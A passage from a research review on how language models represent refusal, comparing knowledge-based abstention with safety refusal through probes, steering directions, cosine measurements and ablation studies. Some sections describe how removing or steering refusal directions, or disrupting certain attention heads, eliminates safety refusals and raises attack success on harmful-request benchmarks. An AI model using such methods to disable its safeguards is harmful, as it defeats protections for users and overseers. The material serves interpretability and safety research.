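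The size of the effects depends on how the replies are labelled. A language model helped label them under written rules, and Du reviewed uncertain cases but not every reply. An earlier keyword-based analysis found effects of 42 to 100 points, but it counted some replies as successes when the model gave an ordinary answer and then added an irrelevant warning, such as "The result is 20" followed by a remark about a Python error. A second check of the new labels rejected 10 of 37 apparent successes in one set, though the largest effect in that set stayed the same. The replies from Qwen3-8B did not get this second check, but excluding that model does not change the overall findings.

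Du and Hu limit their claims to structural impossibility. They also tried questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, a case closer to ordinary ignorance. Adding the direction had a smaller effect on these questions, between 4 and 24 points. They could not test the opposite change properly, because without steering no model acknowledged the missing information more than four times. They warn that models may also abstain through mechanisms the study did not measure.

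### The same gap before instruction tuning

Safety training could have caused the separation by building a refusal mechanism that is not triggered by impossible questions. To check this, Du and Hu compared six instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. A single direction already detected impossible mathematics prompts in the base models, with an average AUC of 0.977. The cosine similarity between this direction and the safety direction was on average only 0.037 higher after instruction tuning. It hardly changed in the 70-billion-parameter Llama pair, although the base model refused too rarely for Du and Hu to verify its safety direction.

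Instruction tuning therefore neither created nor closed the gap. The gap in the base model isn't very surprising, because a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts mostly reflects what the prompts are about, and there's no obvious reason why a model should represent weapons and division by zero similarly. The more useful finding is that models can learn to represent impossibility from ordinary text, before anyone trains them to decline. Improving their replies may then be a matter of teaching them to use this representation, and Du and Hu suggest training on impossible questions directly.

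### Unanswerable is not the same as unknown

The gap can look even larger outside mathematics and code. An informal experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions. The answerable ones come from trivia datasets, and the unanswerable ones are subjective, hypothetical, contradictory or about the future. A linear probe separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

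Together, the two figures suggest that the model nearly always registers that a question is unanswerable but usually answers it anyway. The experiment was correlational, though, so it can't show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

SelfAware's questions are a bigger problem. Someone who asks a philosophical question usually wants a discussion, so abstaining is not clearly the right response. The model also abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Many of the answerable questions it abstained on may have been trivia it didn't know, in which case abstaining was correct. SelfAware can't show this because it only records whether a question has a definite answer.

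A probe could also tell the groups apart by their style. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of SelfAware questions, without any language model's activations, and it reached an AUC of 0.87. Most of what a probe detects on this dataset is therefore available from the wording. This could also explain why, in the Llama experiment, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those it declined. The most typically philosophical questions may be the easiest to identify as unanswerable, and also the ones a chatbot is most likely to discuss.

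Wagner's main experiment separated two properties that abstention studies often combine: whether the question has an answer, and whether the model gets it right. It used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and two sources of information. One was the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities of the words in its answer. The other was the activation at the end of the prompt. The AUCs were:

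| Source | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Activation before the answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence was moderately good at predicting errors but poor at detecting unanswerable questions, so a system that abstains whenever confidence is low would miss many unanswerable questions. The activations contained information about both errors and answerability, but in different directions. The answerability direction grouped questions the model got wrong with those it got right, and separated both from the unanswerable ones. It still did so when Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of the training data, so the grouping wasn't a result of how the training examples were labeled.

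A model can thus represent a trivia question as answerable without knowing the answer. The 97.4% figure for Llama is for questions that nobody can answer, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can tell when it is missing a fact.

### Questions with a false premise

Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Some of the questions rest on a false assumption. Because they all come from one forum, style is less of a clue, and the classifier that used only the words reached an AUC of 0.59. Probes on the activations reached 0.69 to 0.73, and difference-in-means directions reached 0.74 to 0.78. These scores are well below the near-perfect ones on SelfAware, but they suggest that the models represent something about false premises beyond the choice of words.

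Their replies made little use of it. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. Wagner then added an instruction to point out false assumptions, either for every question or only for some:

| When the model was told to challenge false assumptions | False premises challenged | Sound questions wrongly challenged |
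|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% |
| When the probe flagged the question | 42% | 14% |
| For the same number of questions, chosen at random | 26% | 20% |

When told to look for false assumptions in every question, the model also reported them in sound questions. In one reply it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. The instruction made it object more often but did not make it much better at telling false premises from sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B did even worse, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. Using the probe to decide when to give the instruction made both models much more selective.

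This is better evidence for a poor connection than the Llama experiment, because the model was explicitly told to do what the probe did and was still less selective. But it doesn't show that the model "knew" which premises were false, because Wagner trained the probe on labeled examples from the same forum, which the model didn't have, and the probe may have learned which topics attract misconceptions. Detecting a false premise is also not enough to correct it. When told to challenge every false assumption, Llama gave a correction that passed an automatic check on only 47% of the false-premise questions.

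### Measuring the connection from replies alone

Researchers can also measure how well refusals track ignorance without looking inside the model. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Refusal Index, which is the Spearman rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

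Suppose a model has these probabilities for four questions:

| Question | Chance of error | Rank | Chance of refusal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 2 | 20% | 3 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 10% | 2 |
| D | 90% | 4 | 50% | 4 |

The ranks differ by one for B and C and agree for A and D, so the squared differences add up to 2. For four questions without ties, the formula gives:

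Refusal Index = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8

The index measures whether the model refuses the right questions, not how often it refuses. If a more cautious prompt doubled the chance of refusal on every question, the ranks would stay the same and the index would not change.

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly from a single reply, so Pan and colleagues ran each test in two rounds. The model could refuse in the first round, and in the second it had to answer the questions it had refused. They estimated the correlation from how often refusals coincided with wrong answers, using a statistical model of how the two probabilities vary together.

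They tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on five datasets. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged refusals changed refusal rates a lot but changed the index much less. This fits what Wagner found with false premises, where an instruction made the model object more often without making it much more discerning. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index between models, and size also predicted it poorly, while the developer mattered more. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest values, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models all did worse than their accuracy would predict.

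The average index for five open-weight models was 0.48 on questions based on Wikipedia, 0.32 on tests that included passages without the answer, and 0.24 on tests with contradictory passages. Ignorance and refusal are therefore clearly but loosely related in these models.

The poor-connection view predicts a low index, but a low index could also have another cause. A model might refuse the wrong questions because its uncertainty doesn't affect whether it refuses, or because it is poor at predicting which questions it will get wrong. We can't tell which from its replies alone.

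### Whether the model recognizes its ignorance at all

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests that, for ordinary facts, some models have little recognition of what they don't know, and so little basis for refusing. It compared probes on activations with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. A probe counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it outperforms the best of these classifiers.

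The test used 784 questions, including obscure ones whose answers were probably in the training data. One was who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Rod Steiger won, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else. The probe on the model's activations predicted whether it would be right only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the question features did. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the features. The overall gain held up when the researcher repeated the test on random subsamples of the questions, but the result for the obscure questions was consistent with no difference.

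Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never refused one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It may have refused because of the date in the question rather than because it recognised a gap in its knowledge. Its failure to say "I don't know" about an obscure film could be a failure to recognise the gap.

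The activations helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, adding 7.4 points over the question features in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. So refusal was easier to predict from the activations than the model's chance of being right, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models recognized their ignorance clearly but failed to act on it.

Steering Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal turned 77% of its refusals into wrong answers at the strongest setting, while 93% of previously correct answers stayed correct. Steering it towards refusal made almost every wrong answer open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only about 30% of these replies ended in refusal. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing it to begin with such a phrase, without changing its activations, had about the same result. The steering direction seems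 to control how the reply begins and to have little effect on whether the model has the fact.

This pattern does not hold for every small model. Using Llama 3.2 3B's activations improved predictions of whether its answers were correct by 21 to 25 points on two standard trivia datasets, and much of this gain remained when the researcher applied the probe to a different dataset without retraining it. Training is a more likely explanation than size, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only about 6 points on one of the same datasets. Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and trained it to refuse them, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar step. Llama 3.2 3B also declined 97.5% of the questions about events after its cutoff that it failed to answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen3-1.7B. Recognising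 ignorance and refusing because of it may therefore both depend on whether developers train for them.

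## Why measurements of the overlap disagree

Published cosine similarities between the directions for knowledge refusal and safety refusal range from slightly below 0 to 0.79. At 0.79 the two directions would largely coincide, while near 0 they would have almost nothing in common. The researchers all calculated each direction by subtracting one group average from another. The table lists these measurements, along with two comparisons of safety refusal with something close to ignorance.

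| Study | Model | Safety refusal compared with | How the prompts match | Layer | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | Missing knowledge | Contrasting pairs | Average of all layers | 0.049 |
| Aaliyan | Llama-3.1-8B | Missing knowledge | Contrasting pairs | Highest layer | 0.183 |
| Aaliyan | Qwen3-8B | Missing knowledge | Contrasting pairs | Strongest for safety | −0.039 |
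| Aaliyan | Gemma-2-9B | Missing knowledge | Contrasting pairs | Strongest for safety | 0.123 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Invented people and works | Within each pair | Most effective for each direction | 0.190 |
| Son and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, original and retrained | Invented or unverifiable targets | Within pairs and across both kinds of refusal | Highest layer | 0.699–0.794 |
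| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Requests beyond the model's abilities | Not matched | Layer 20 | 0.297 or 0.692 |
| Du and Hu | 11 models | Impossible mathematics and code | Only the impossible questions | One chosen layer per model | 0.240, or 0.087 after a correction |

The choice of model explains little of the spread, and the prompts matter much more. Gemma-2-9B produced an overlap of 0.123 in one experiment and 0.711 in another, and the Llama and Qwen families also have both low and high values. The six models that Son and colleagues tested all had values within 0.1 of one another.

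### Pairs that differ in a single slot

Itai and colleagues computed three directions in Qwen3-4B, one for each of the sources of abstention that Wen and colleagues distinguish. They wrote pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in the slot that gives the model a reason to abstain:

- *Ambiguity.* A question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale* loses the year, so more than one film fits.
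- *Missing knowledge.* An invented novel takes the place of a real one.
- *Human values.* A request for a tutorial on something harmful becomes a request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan.

A language model, Kimi-K3, built and checked the pairs using existing datasets. The knowledge questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and the harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Each direction was computed from 64 pairs and tested on another 128.

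Adding or subtracting each direction in the middle layers changed how often the model abstained, while random directions of the same size had no clear effect. For example, the unmodified model confidently gave 1940 as the year "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

Itai and colleagues also computed directions the more usual way, from refused and answerable prompts in separate datasets. These directions changed the model's behavior less than the matched ones did for all three kinds of abstention. A likely reason is that separate datasets also differ in subject and style, so moving the model along these directions partly changes subject and style instead of abstention. However, the test favored the matched directions because its prompts were constructed the same way as theirs. The researchers have not tested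 whether the matched directions work as well on other prompts.

Itai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.190 between the directions for missing knowledge and human values, 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and human values. They conclude that the directions partly share a component. They took each direction from the layer where it worked best, which was layer 19 for missing knowledge, 17 for human values and 20 for ambiguity. Each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so a direction from layer 17 should still mean much the same two layers later, but taking both directions from the same layer could give a somewhat different similarity.

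### Effects from one kind of refusal to another

Steering the model along the ambiguity direction changed how often it declined knowledge questions but did not affect safety refusals. Steering along the knowledge direction affected both safety refusals and abstention on ambiguous questions.

In one case, the unmodified model pointed out that there is no country called Pineworth. With the ambiguity direction subtracted, it said that the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson wrote Pineworth's national anthem. Weakening the safety direction also produced an invented answer to a knowledge question, the name of an actress who does not exist.

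The cosines fit the results for the ambiguity direction, which is closer to the knowledge direction than to the safety one. But any side effect should be small, because a push of 10 units along the ambiguity direction moves the activation only 1.6 units along the knowledge direction. That may be enough to produce the side effect, since the matched directions had a noticeable effect even at low strength. Alternatively, later layers may turn a signal of ambiguity into a signal of missing knowledge, which a cosine measured in the middle of the network would not show.

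### Matching within a pair and across kinds of refusal

Itai et al. and Son et al. both matched each refused prompt with an answerable one, but Itai et al. found a cosine of 0.190 and Son et al. found cosines of 0.7 to 0.8. Matching within pairs therefore can't explain why the overlap is large or small.

The experiments differ in how closely their knowledge pairs resemble their safety pairs. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the knowledge pairs are trivia questions and the safety pairs are mostly instructions, so the two kinds of pair have little in common. Son and colleagues wrote all four prompts in a set from one template, so their knowledge pairs and safety pairs contain similar requests. Sometimes the prompts within each pair also differ in the same way. In the phone-number example, both pairs replace a person with an institution.

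A toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each direction consists of a refusal component, which both directions share, and a second component that reflects whatever else changed in the prompts. Let the shared component have length 1 and each of the others have length t. If all three are at right angles to one another, then:

cosine = 1 / (1 + t²)

The cosine is 0.8 when t = 0.5 and 0.2 when t = 2, so the same shared component could produce either published result, depending on how much else the prompts changed. A large t is plausible for the pairs in which meal planning replaces a harmful task, because this changes most of what the request is about. The template sets have the opposite problem. If both kinds of pair share a change unrelated to refusal, that change adds to the shared component and raises the cosine.

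The studies also use different kinds of prohibited requests. AdvBench contains overtly harmful instructions. The three largest of Son and colleagues' 20 categories concern fabricated official messages, access to personal data, and the misuse or forgery of documents, and make up 61 of the 213 sets. Some of these requests resemble questions the model can't answer. A model asked for a private individual's phone number might decline because it shouldn't give the number, but it probably doesn't have the number either.

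### When the dataset matters more than the reason for refusing

Unmatched prompts can raise cosine similarity as well as lower it. Joad and colleagues compared refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B at a single layer and token position, so only the prompts varied. They computed one direction from requests in the CoCoNot dataset that were beyond the model's abilities. Its cosine similarity was 0.297 with a safety direction from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, and 0.692 with a safety direction from CoCoNot's own safety prompts.

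The two safety directions had a similarity of 0.663, so CoCoNot's safety direction was slightly closer to a capability direction from the same dataset than to a safety direction from a different dataset.

A possible explanation is that the researchers computed all three directions by subtracting the average of the same harmless WildGuardMix prompts. Any general difference between CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, such as in typical length or style, therefore remains in both CoCoNot directions and makes them more alike. It largely cancels out of the WildGuardMix safety direction, because both groups of prompts used to compute that direction came from WildGuardMix.

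Subtracting the same group twice can also create an overlap by itself. Let A and B be the averages of two refused groups and C the average of the answered prompts. Suppose that all three have length 1 and are at right angles, so that the groups have nothing in common:

- The directions are A − C and B − C, and each has length √2.
- Multiplying them number by number and adding up the products gives 1, because only the product of C with itself remains.
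- The cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

Real averages won't be exactly at right angles, and the cosine of 0.297 shows that a shared control group doesn't guarantee a value near 0.5. But a moderate cosine between directions that share a control group is weak evidence that the refusals share a mechanism. Itai and colleagues and Son and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate controls for each kind of refusal.

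### Keeping only the prompts that models refused

Son and colleagues kept only sets in which every model declined and answered as intended, so each of their directions contrasts activations just before a refusal with those just before an answer. Itai and colleagues chose their pairs by whether a model should abstain. Qwen3-4B declined every harmful request in their test set, but not every question about something made up.

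If the model answered some of the prompts in the refused group, the part of the direction that reflects the coming refusal is weaker. In the toy model with t = 0.5, if the language model declined only half of the knowledge prompts, the shared component of the knowledge direction would be half as long. The cosine would fall from 0.8 to 0.63, still far above 0.190.

Other results also suggest that this selection is not the main cause. Aaliyan's model usually declined both kinds of prompt before any intervention, yet the cosines were still small. Joad and colleagues computed two directions for Gemma-2-9B, each contrasting prompts it refused with prompts it accepted. One used harmful prompts and the other used harmless ones, and their average similarity was only 0.28. The direction for harmless prompts was less stable than the others in the study, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

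### Layers and token positions

Son and colleagues report the overlap at the layer where it is greatest, whereas Aaliyan's figure of 0.049 is an average over all layers. An average is likely to be lower because it includes layers where one or both directions may have little to do with refusing. But Aaliyan's figure rises only to 0.183 at the layer with the greatest overlap. In Son and colleagues' models, the overlap also stayed high after its peak, so their result doesn't come from a single unusual layer.

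The choice of token could matter too. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, activations that mostly reflected harm were a few tokens away from those that mostly reflected the coming refusal. Son and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, as did Itai and colleagues. But in Itai and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before replying, so the last prompt token came right before this reasoning rather than right before an apology.

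If part of the overlap Son and colleagues measured comes from the model preparing to write words such as "I'm sorry", reasoning mode would reduce it. Itai and colleagues found that steering had nearly the same effects with reasoning switched off, so a large difference between the modes is less likely. But they computed their cosines with reasoning on. Recomputing them with reasoning off would be a simple test of this explanation.

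### Removing variation that ordinary prompts share

Du and Hu's mean cosine fell from 0.240 to 0.087, with the same models and prompts, when they removed the 100 main components of variation among answerable questions. Individual values ranged from 0.057 to 0.781 before the removal and from 0.020 to 0.130 after it, so this one choice of method moved at least one cosine from near the top of the published range to near the bottom.

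Du and Hu had removed these components from the impossibility direction but not from the safety direction. Removing them from both gave almost the same average, 0.097. They calculated that, on average, the removed components accounted for 81% of the size of the uncorrected cosine, and they attribute this shared part to topic, format and sentence structure.

If they are right, the corrected figure is the better measure of whether the directions concern the same decision. But the correction could remove too much, because some answerable questions may come closer than others to making a model object, and the removed components could include that variation. Neither Itai and colleagues nor Son and colleagues removed these components, so the correction can't explain why their results differ. Applying it to the template sets would show how much of the overlap comes from general features of the prompts.

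### A "common component" is the cosine restated

Each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two, which Son and colleagues take as a sign that the dominant part of each is shared. Both that component and the remainder of 0.32 to 0.39 at right angles to it can be calculated from the cosine between the two directions.

Let two directions of length 1 have cosine c. The midway line runs along their sum, whose squared length is 1 + 1 + 2c. The component of either direction along this line is:

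(1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

The squares of the component and the remainder must add up to 1, so the remainder is √((1 − c) / 2). For the cosines in question, this gives:

| Cosine | Component along the midway line | Remainder | Share of one direction's squared length along the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.745 (retrained Llama) | 0.93 | 0.36 | 56% |
| 0.190 (Qwen3-4B) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 4% |
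| 0.049 (Llama-3.1-8B, average) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0% |

Even two directions at right angles have a "common component" of 0.71, because there is always a line midway between them. A value of 0.93 therefore indicates less overlap than it appears to. Entering Son and colleagues' lowest and highest cosines, 0.699 and 0.794, reproduces both of their ranges.

The last column, the cosine squared, is easier to interpret. In the retrained Llama model, slightly more than half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. This is a large overlap, but almost half is unshared.

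### How much overlap chance would produce

A small cosine can still be larger than expected by chance. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That is 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 dimensions) and 0.020 for Qwen3-4B (2,560 dimensions).

By this standard, Aaliyan's highest value of 0.183 is nearly 12 standard deviations above 0, and Itai and colleagues' 0.190 is between nine and ten. Picking the layer with the highest value makes Aaliyan's result look somewhat more unusual than it is, but any random pair would still be extremely unlikely to reach 0.183. Du and Hu's corrected values are also 2 to 13 times their random baseline. Directions like these are nearly orthogonal, but that doesn't mean they are unrelated.

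Random directions are a weak baseline, though. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two contrasts unrelated to refusal, such as formal versus casual wording and history versus sport, would probably also overlap by more than 0.02. A cosine of 0.190 could come from this uneven variation, as most of Du and Hu's uncorrected overlap apparently did.

Son and colleagues describe a test that looks stricter, in which they randomly swap the knowledge and safety labels within each set and recompute the cosine. Swapping the labels mixes both kinds of refusal into each average, which makes the two averages more alike, so the recomputed cosine isn't the overlap expected by chance. The test could show that the two kinds of refusal differ, but not that they are more alike than unrelated contrasts would be.

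### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use a single model, with the layer and token position fixed in advance. It would also need at least two independently written datasets for each kind of refusal, with separate controls, so that researchers could compare three cosines:

- *The same kind of refusal in different datasets.* This sets a realistic upper limit, since even one kind of refusal won't produce identical directions from different prompts.
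- *Different kinds of refusal in different datasets.* This is the overlap of interest, without help from shared templates.
- *Unrelated contrasts.* Pairs of answerable questions that differ in style or topic would show how much overlap arises without any refusal.

If knowledge and safety refusals overlapped nearly as much as the upper limit allows, they would share most of what researchers can measure this way. If they overlapped no more than unrelated contrasts do, the cosine would not be evidence of a shared component.

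Joad and colleagues provide part of the upper limit on how similar two measured directions for safety refusals can be. In Gemma-2-9B, directions computed from different samples of the same data had an average similarity of 0.92. A direction computed from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones in a different dataset had a similarity of only 0.70 to the original. Sampling noise therefore lowers similarity only slightly, while changing the dataset lowers it much more, even when the kind of refusal stays the same.

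Son and colleagues' figure for the same model is 0.711, so knowledge and safety refusals written from one template look about as alike as safety refusals from two different datasets. Either the two kinds of refusal share nearly everything, or the shared template raises the cosine enough to offset a real difference between them. The cosine is consistent with both explanations. The overlap itself is well established for prompts of this type, since it appeared in the original six models, in the two newer ones and in a second set of prompts.

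The low figures are also credible, but they bear on a different claim, that a single direction represents both not knowing a fact and being asked for something plainly harmful. Aaliyan's highest value (0.183) and Itai and colleagues' result (0.190) are almost the same, although they come from different models and prompts. Both are so far below 0.70 that sampling noise or an ordinary change of dataset is unlikely to explain the gap. They count against the single-direction claim but don't rule out a smaller shared component, which the other differences between such prompts could easily hide. The average of 0.049 adds little evidence, because it depends on how many uninformative layers it includes.

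None of these studies compares knowledge directions from different datasets, so the upper limit on similarity for knowledge refusal is still unknown. Researchers could estimate it by computing two directions in the same model, one from Itai and colleagues' questions about invented works and one from Son and colleagues' knowledge prompts. If the similarity between those two were only about 0.2, the 0.190 between knowledge and safety would no longer be evidence that the reason for refusing makes much difference.

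## Whether changing one kind of refusal changes the other

Researchers have to change one kind of refusal and measure both to find out whether teaching a model to say "I don't know" also changes how it handles forbidden requests. They can't infer this from the angle between two directions. They have added directions, removed them and retrained models, and the answer depends partly on which method they used.

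### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues made the widest comparison, computing a refusal direction for each of 11 categories of prompt. Six cover safety and policy, including hate speech, crime and professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two cover incomplete or indeterminate requests. The last comes from XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. No category covers questions the model lacks the facts to answer, such as who directed an obscure film, so the results are only indirect evidence about knowledge refusal.

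In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It ranged from −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. The directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and policy (including XSTest) and one for capability limits and unclear requests. The published values average 0.71 within the first cluster, 0.64 within the second and 0.42 between the two. Ten of the 11 directions share a control group, which can raise these figures (see the previous section).

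### Adding a direction

To test whether the directions have different effects, Joad and colleagues added each one while the model answered the same 200 prompts. Half the prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and the unmodified model refused half of each group. A useful direction would make the model refuse more of the harmful prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones.

At full strength, no direction did this. Whichever one the researchers added, Gemma refused nearly everything, so its accuracy stayed at about 50%. They conclude that all the directions work like a single control knob. At 60% of that strength, however, the directions still differed:

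| Direction added to Gemma | Harmful refused, 60% strength | Harmless refused, 60% strength | Harmful refused, full strength | Harmless refused, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 94% | 47% | 98% | 88% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 95% | 69% | 99% | 96% |
| Requests treating it as a person | 100% | 66% | 100% | 97% |
| General safety | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
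| Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical behavior occurs at high strength. The absolute rates need some caution because over-refusal was only 20% to 29% at the weakest strength, even though the model was supposed to refuse half of the harmless prompts without any steering.

The pattern also had exceptions in other models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, adding the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect, leaving both rates at about 50%.

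The direction's effect on the type of refusal was clearest in Gemma. With either capability direction added, Gemma cited its own limits every time it refused a harmful prompt. Llama-3-8B was less consistent, and with one of those directions it most often gave a safety reason.

The subjects of the prompts don't fully explain this. When the researchers rewrote the safety prompts as capability requests on the same subjects and recomputed the direction, capability-style refusals rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. But rewriting the safety prompts as unclear requests did not increase refusals that cited a lack of clarity.

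### Removing a direction

Removing a direction had less uniform effects. Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma and tested the model on 47 prompts per category, all of which it had previously refused. Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the prompts in the safety and policy categories and XSTest, and 34% to 45% in the other four categories.

The safety direction therefore matters much more for safety refusals, but removing it also eliminated over half of the other refusals. Llama and Qwen likewise kept more refusals in most non-safety categories. Their results are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the prompts based on what Gemma refused.

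A second test used a pooled set of prompts that Gemma had refused. Removing a general safety direction eliminated 96% of the safety and policy refusals but only 25% of the others. In the same kind of test on Qwen-7B-Chat, the figures were 92% and 76%, so the separation was much weaker. The results also depended heavily on which prompts were used to compute the direction. Removing another direction from the same safety dataset eliminated under 2% of Gemma's refusals.

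A toy model shows how adding a direction can hide a difference that removing it reveals. Suppose a model has one signal for harm and one for lack of clarity, and refuses when they add up to more than 5:

| Request | Harm | Lack of clarity | Normally | Harm signal removed | Clarity signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 8 | 0 | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Very unclear | 1 | 7 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
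| Somewhat harmful and unclear | 3 | 4 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Clear and harmless | 0 | 1 | Answers | Answers | Answers |

Removing the signals one at a time shows that different refusals depend on different signals. Adding 10 to either signal doesn't show this difference, because the model then refuses all four requests. The request with some of both signals also shows why removing a safety direction could eliminate some refusals that aren't mainly about safety.

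### A partial crossover in one small model

The toy model has a double dissociation, since each removal spares a refusal that the other eliminates. Joad and colleagues came closest to finding one in Qwen-1.8B-Chat:

| Direction removed | Safety and policy refusals lost | Capability and unclear-request refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 84% | 44% |
| Indeterminate requests | 15% | 51% |

The crossover is only partial, because removing the crime direction eliminated many refusals in both groups. Removing any of the other three non-safety directions eliminated at most 29% of the refusals in its own group.

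The pattern also did not carry over cleanly to larger models. In Gemma and Qwen-7B-Chat, removing a non-safety direction eliminated at most 7% of either safety or non-safety refusals. In Llama, removing the direction for indeterminate requests eliminated 50% of the non-safety refusals (those about capability or unclear requests) and 7% of the safety refusals. But removing the hate speech direction also affected the non-safety refusals more, so they may just have been easier to eliminate.

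Joad and colleagues also argue that the categories share a component. They report that removing a direction computed from all 11 categories eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. In their detailed results, removing directions sampled the way they describe eliminated 27% to 46% on average, so the shared component may be smaller than the main figures suggest.

### A shared core and specialised features

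Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions had such similar effects. For each category, they listed the 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features most closely associated with refusal. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, whereas 11 random lists of the same length would almost never share even one.

They call these features a reusable core. Other features appeared in only one or a few lists, and some seemed to respond to narrow subjects such as stock tips, portrait drawing or audio transcription. On this account, two directions can differ because they combine the features differently, but adding either one strongly enough activates much of the same core. Steering with only the top ten features for a category also made Gemma refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, while random features had much weaker effects.

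The size of the core is less certain than its existence. Only a small fraction of features is active on any one prompt, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. These could recur across lists for reasons unrelated to refusal. Most of the lists were also made by comparing refused prompts with the same harmless ones, which would make the lists more alike.

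### When a more truthful model becomes less safe

Developers who try to reduce false statements could accidentally change safety refusals too. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tests this, mainly in Llama-3-8B. It defines hallucination as a false statement by a model that has access to the correct fact. The experiments therefore measure truthfulness, not how often a model says "I don't know".

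They first tried two existing methods that make a model more truthful by changing its activations as it writes. Both improved its answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. But both raised the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe reply.

The researchers then trained a small addition to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, which gave them a direction towards hallucination. Steering the other way made the model more accurate, but at a growing cost to safety:

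| Push towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Mild | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strongest | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

StrongReject, like AdvBench, is a set of harmful requests. Accuracy rose by less than 12 percentage points, while the attack success rate went from under 1% to at least two-thirds. Part of the rise in attack success could be general damage, because a strong push in almost any direction might weaken safety training. An equally strong push in a random direction would have been a useful comparison.

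### Attention heads that carry both signals

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention heads. They disabled each head in turn and measured how the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer changed:

influence = fall for the wrong answer − fall for the right answer

If disabling a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.2, the difference, 0.3, is the head's influence toward the wrong answer. The researchers called such heads *hallucination heads* and found them mostly in the middle and later layers. They identified *refusal heads* in the same way, by comparing a refusal with a harmful reply.

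The two groups of heads overlapped noticeably. The push towards truthfulness weakened heads in both, and when the researchers disrupted 20 of the overlapping heads in the original model, it gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts more often. They conclude that some heads carry information about both hallucination and refusal, so reducing hallucination can weaken refusal.

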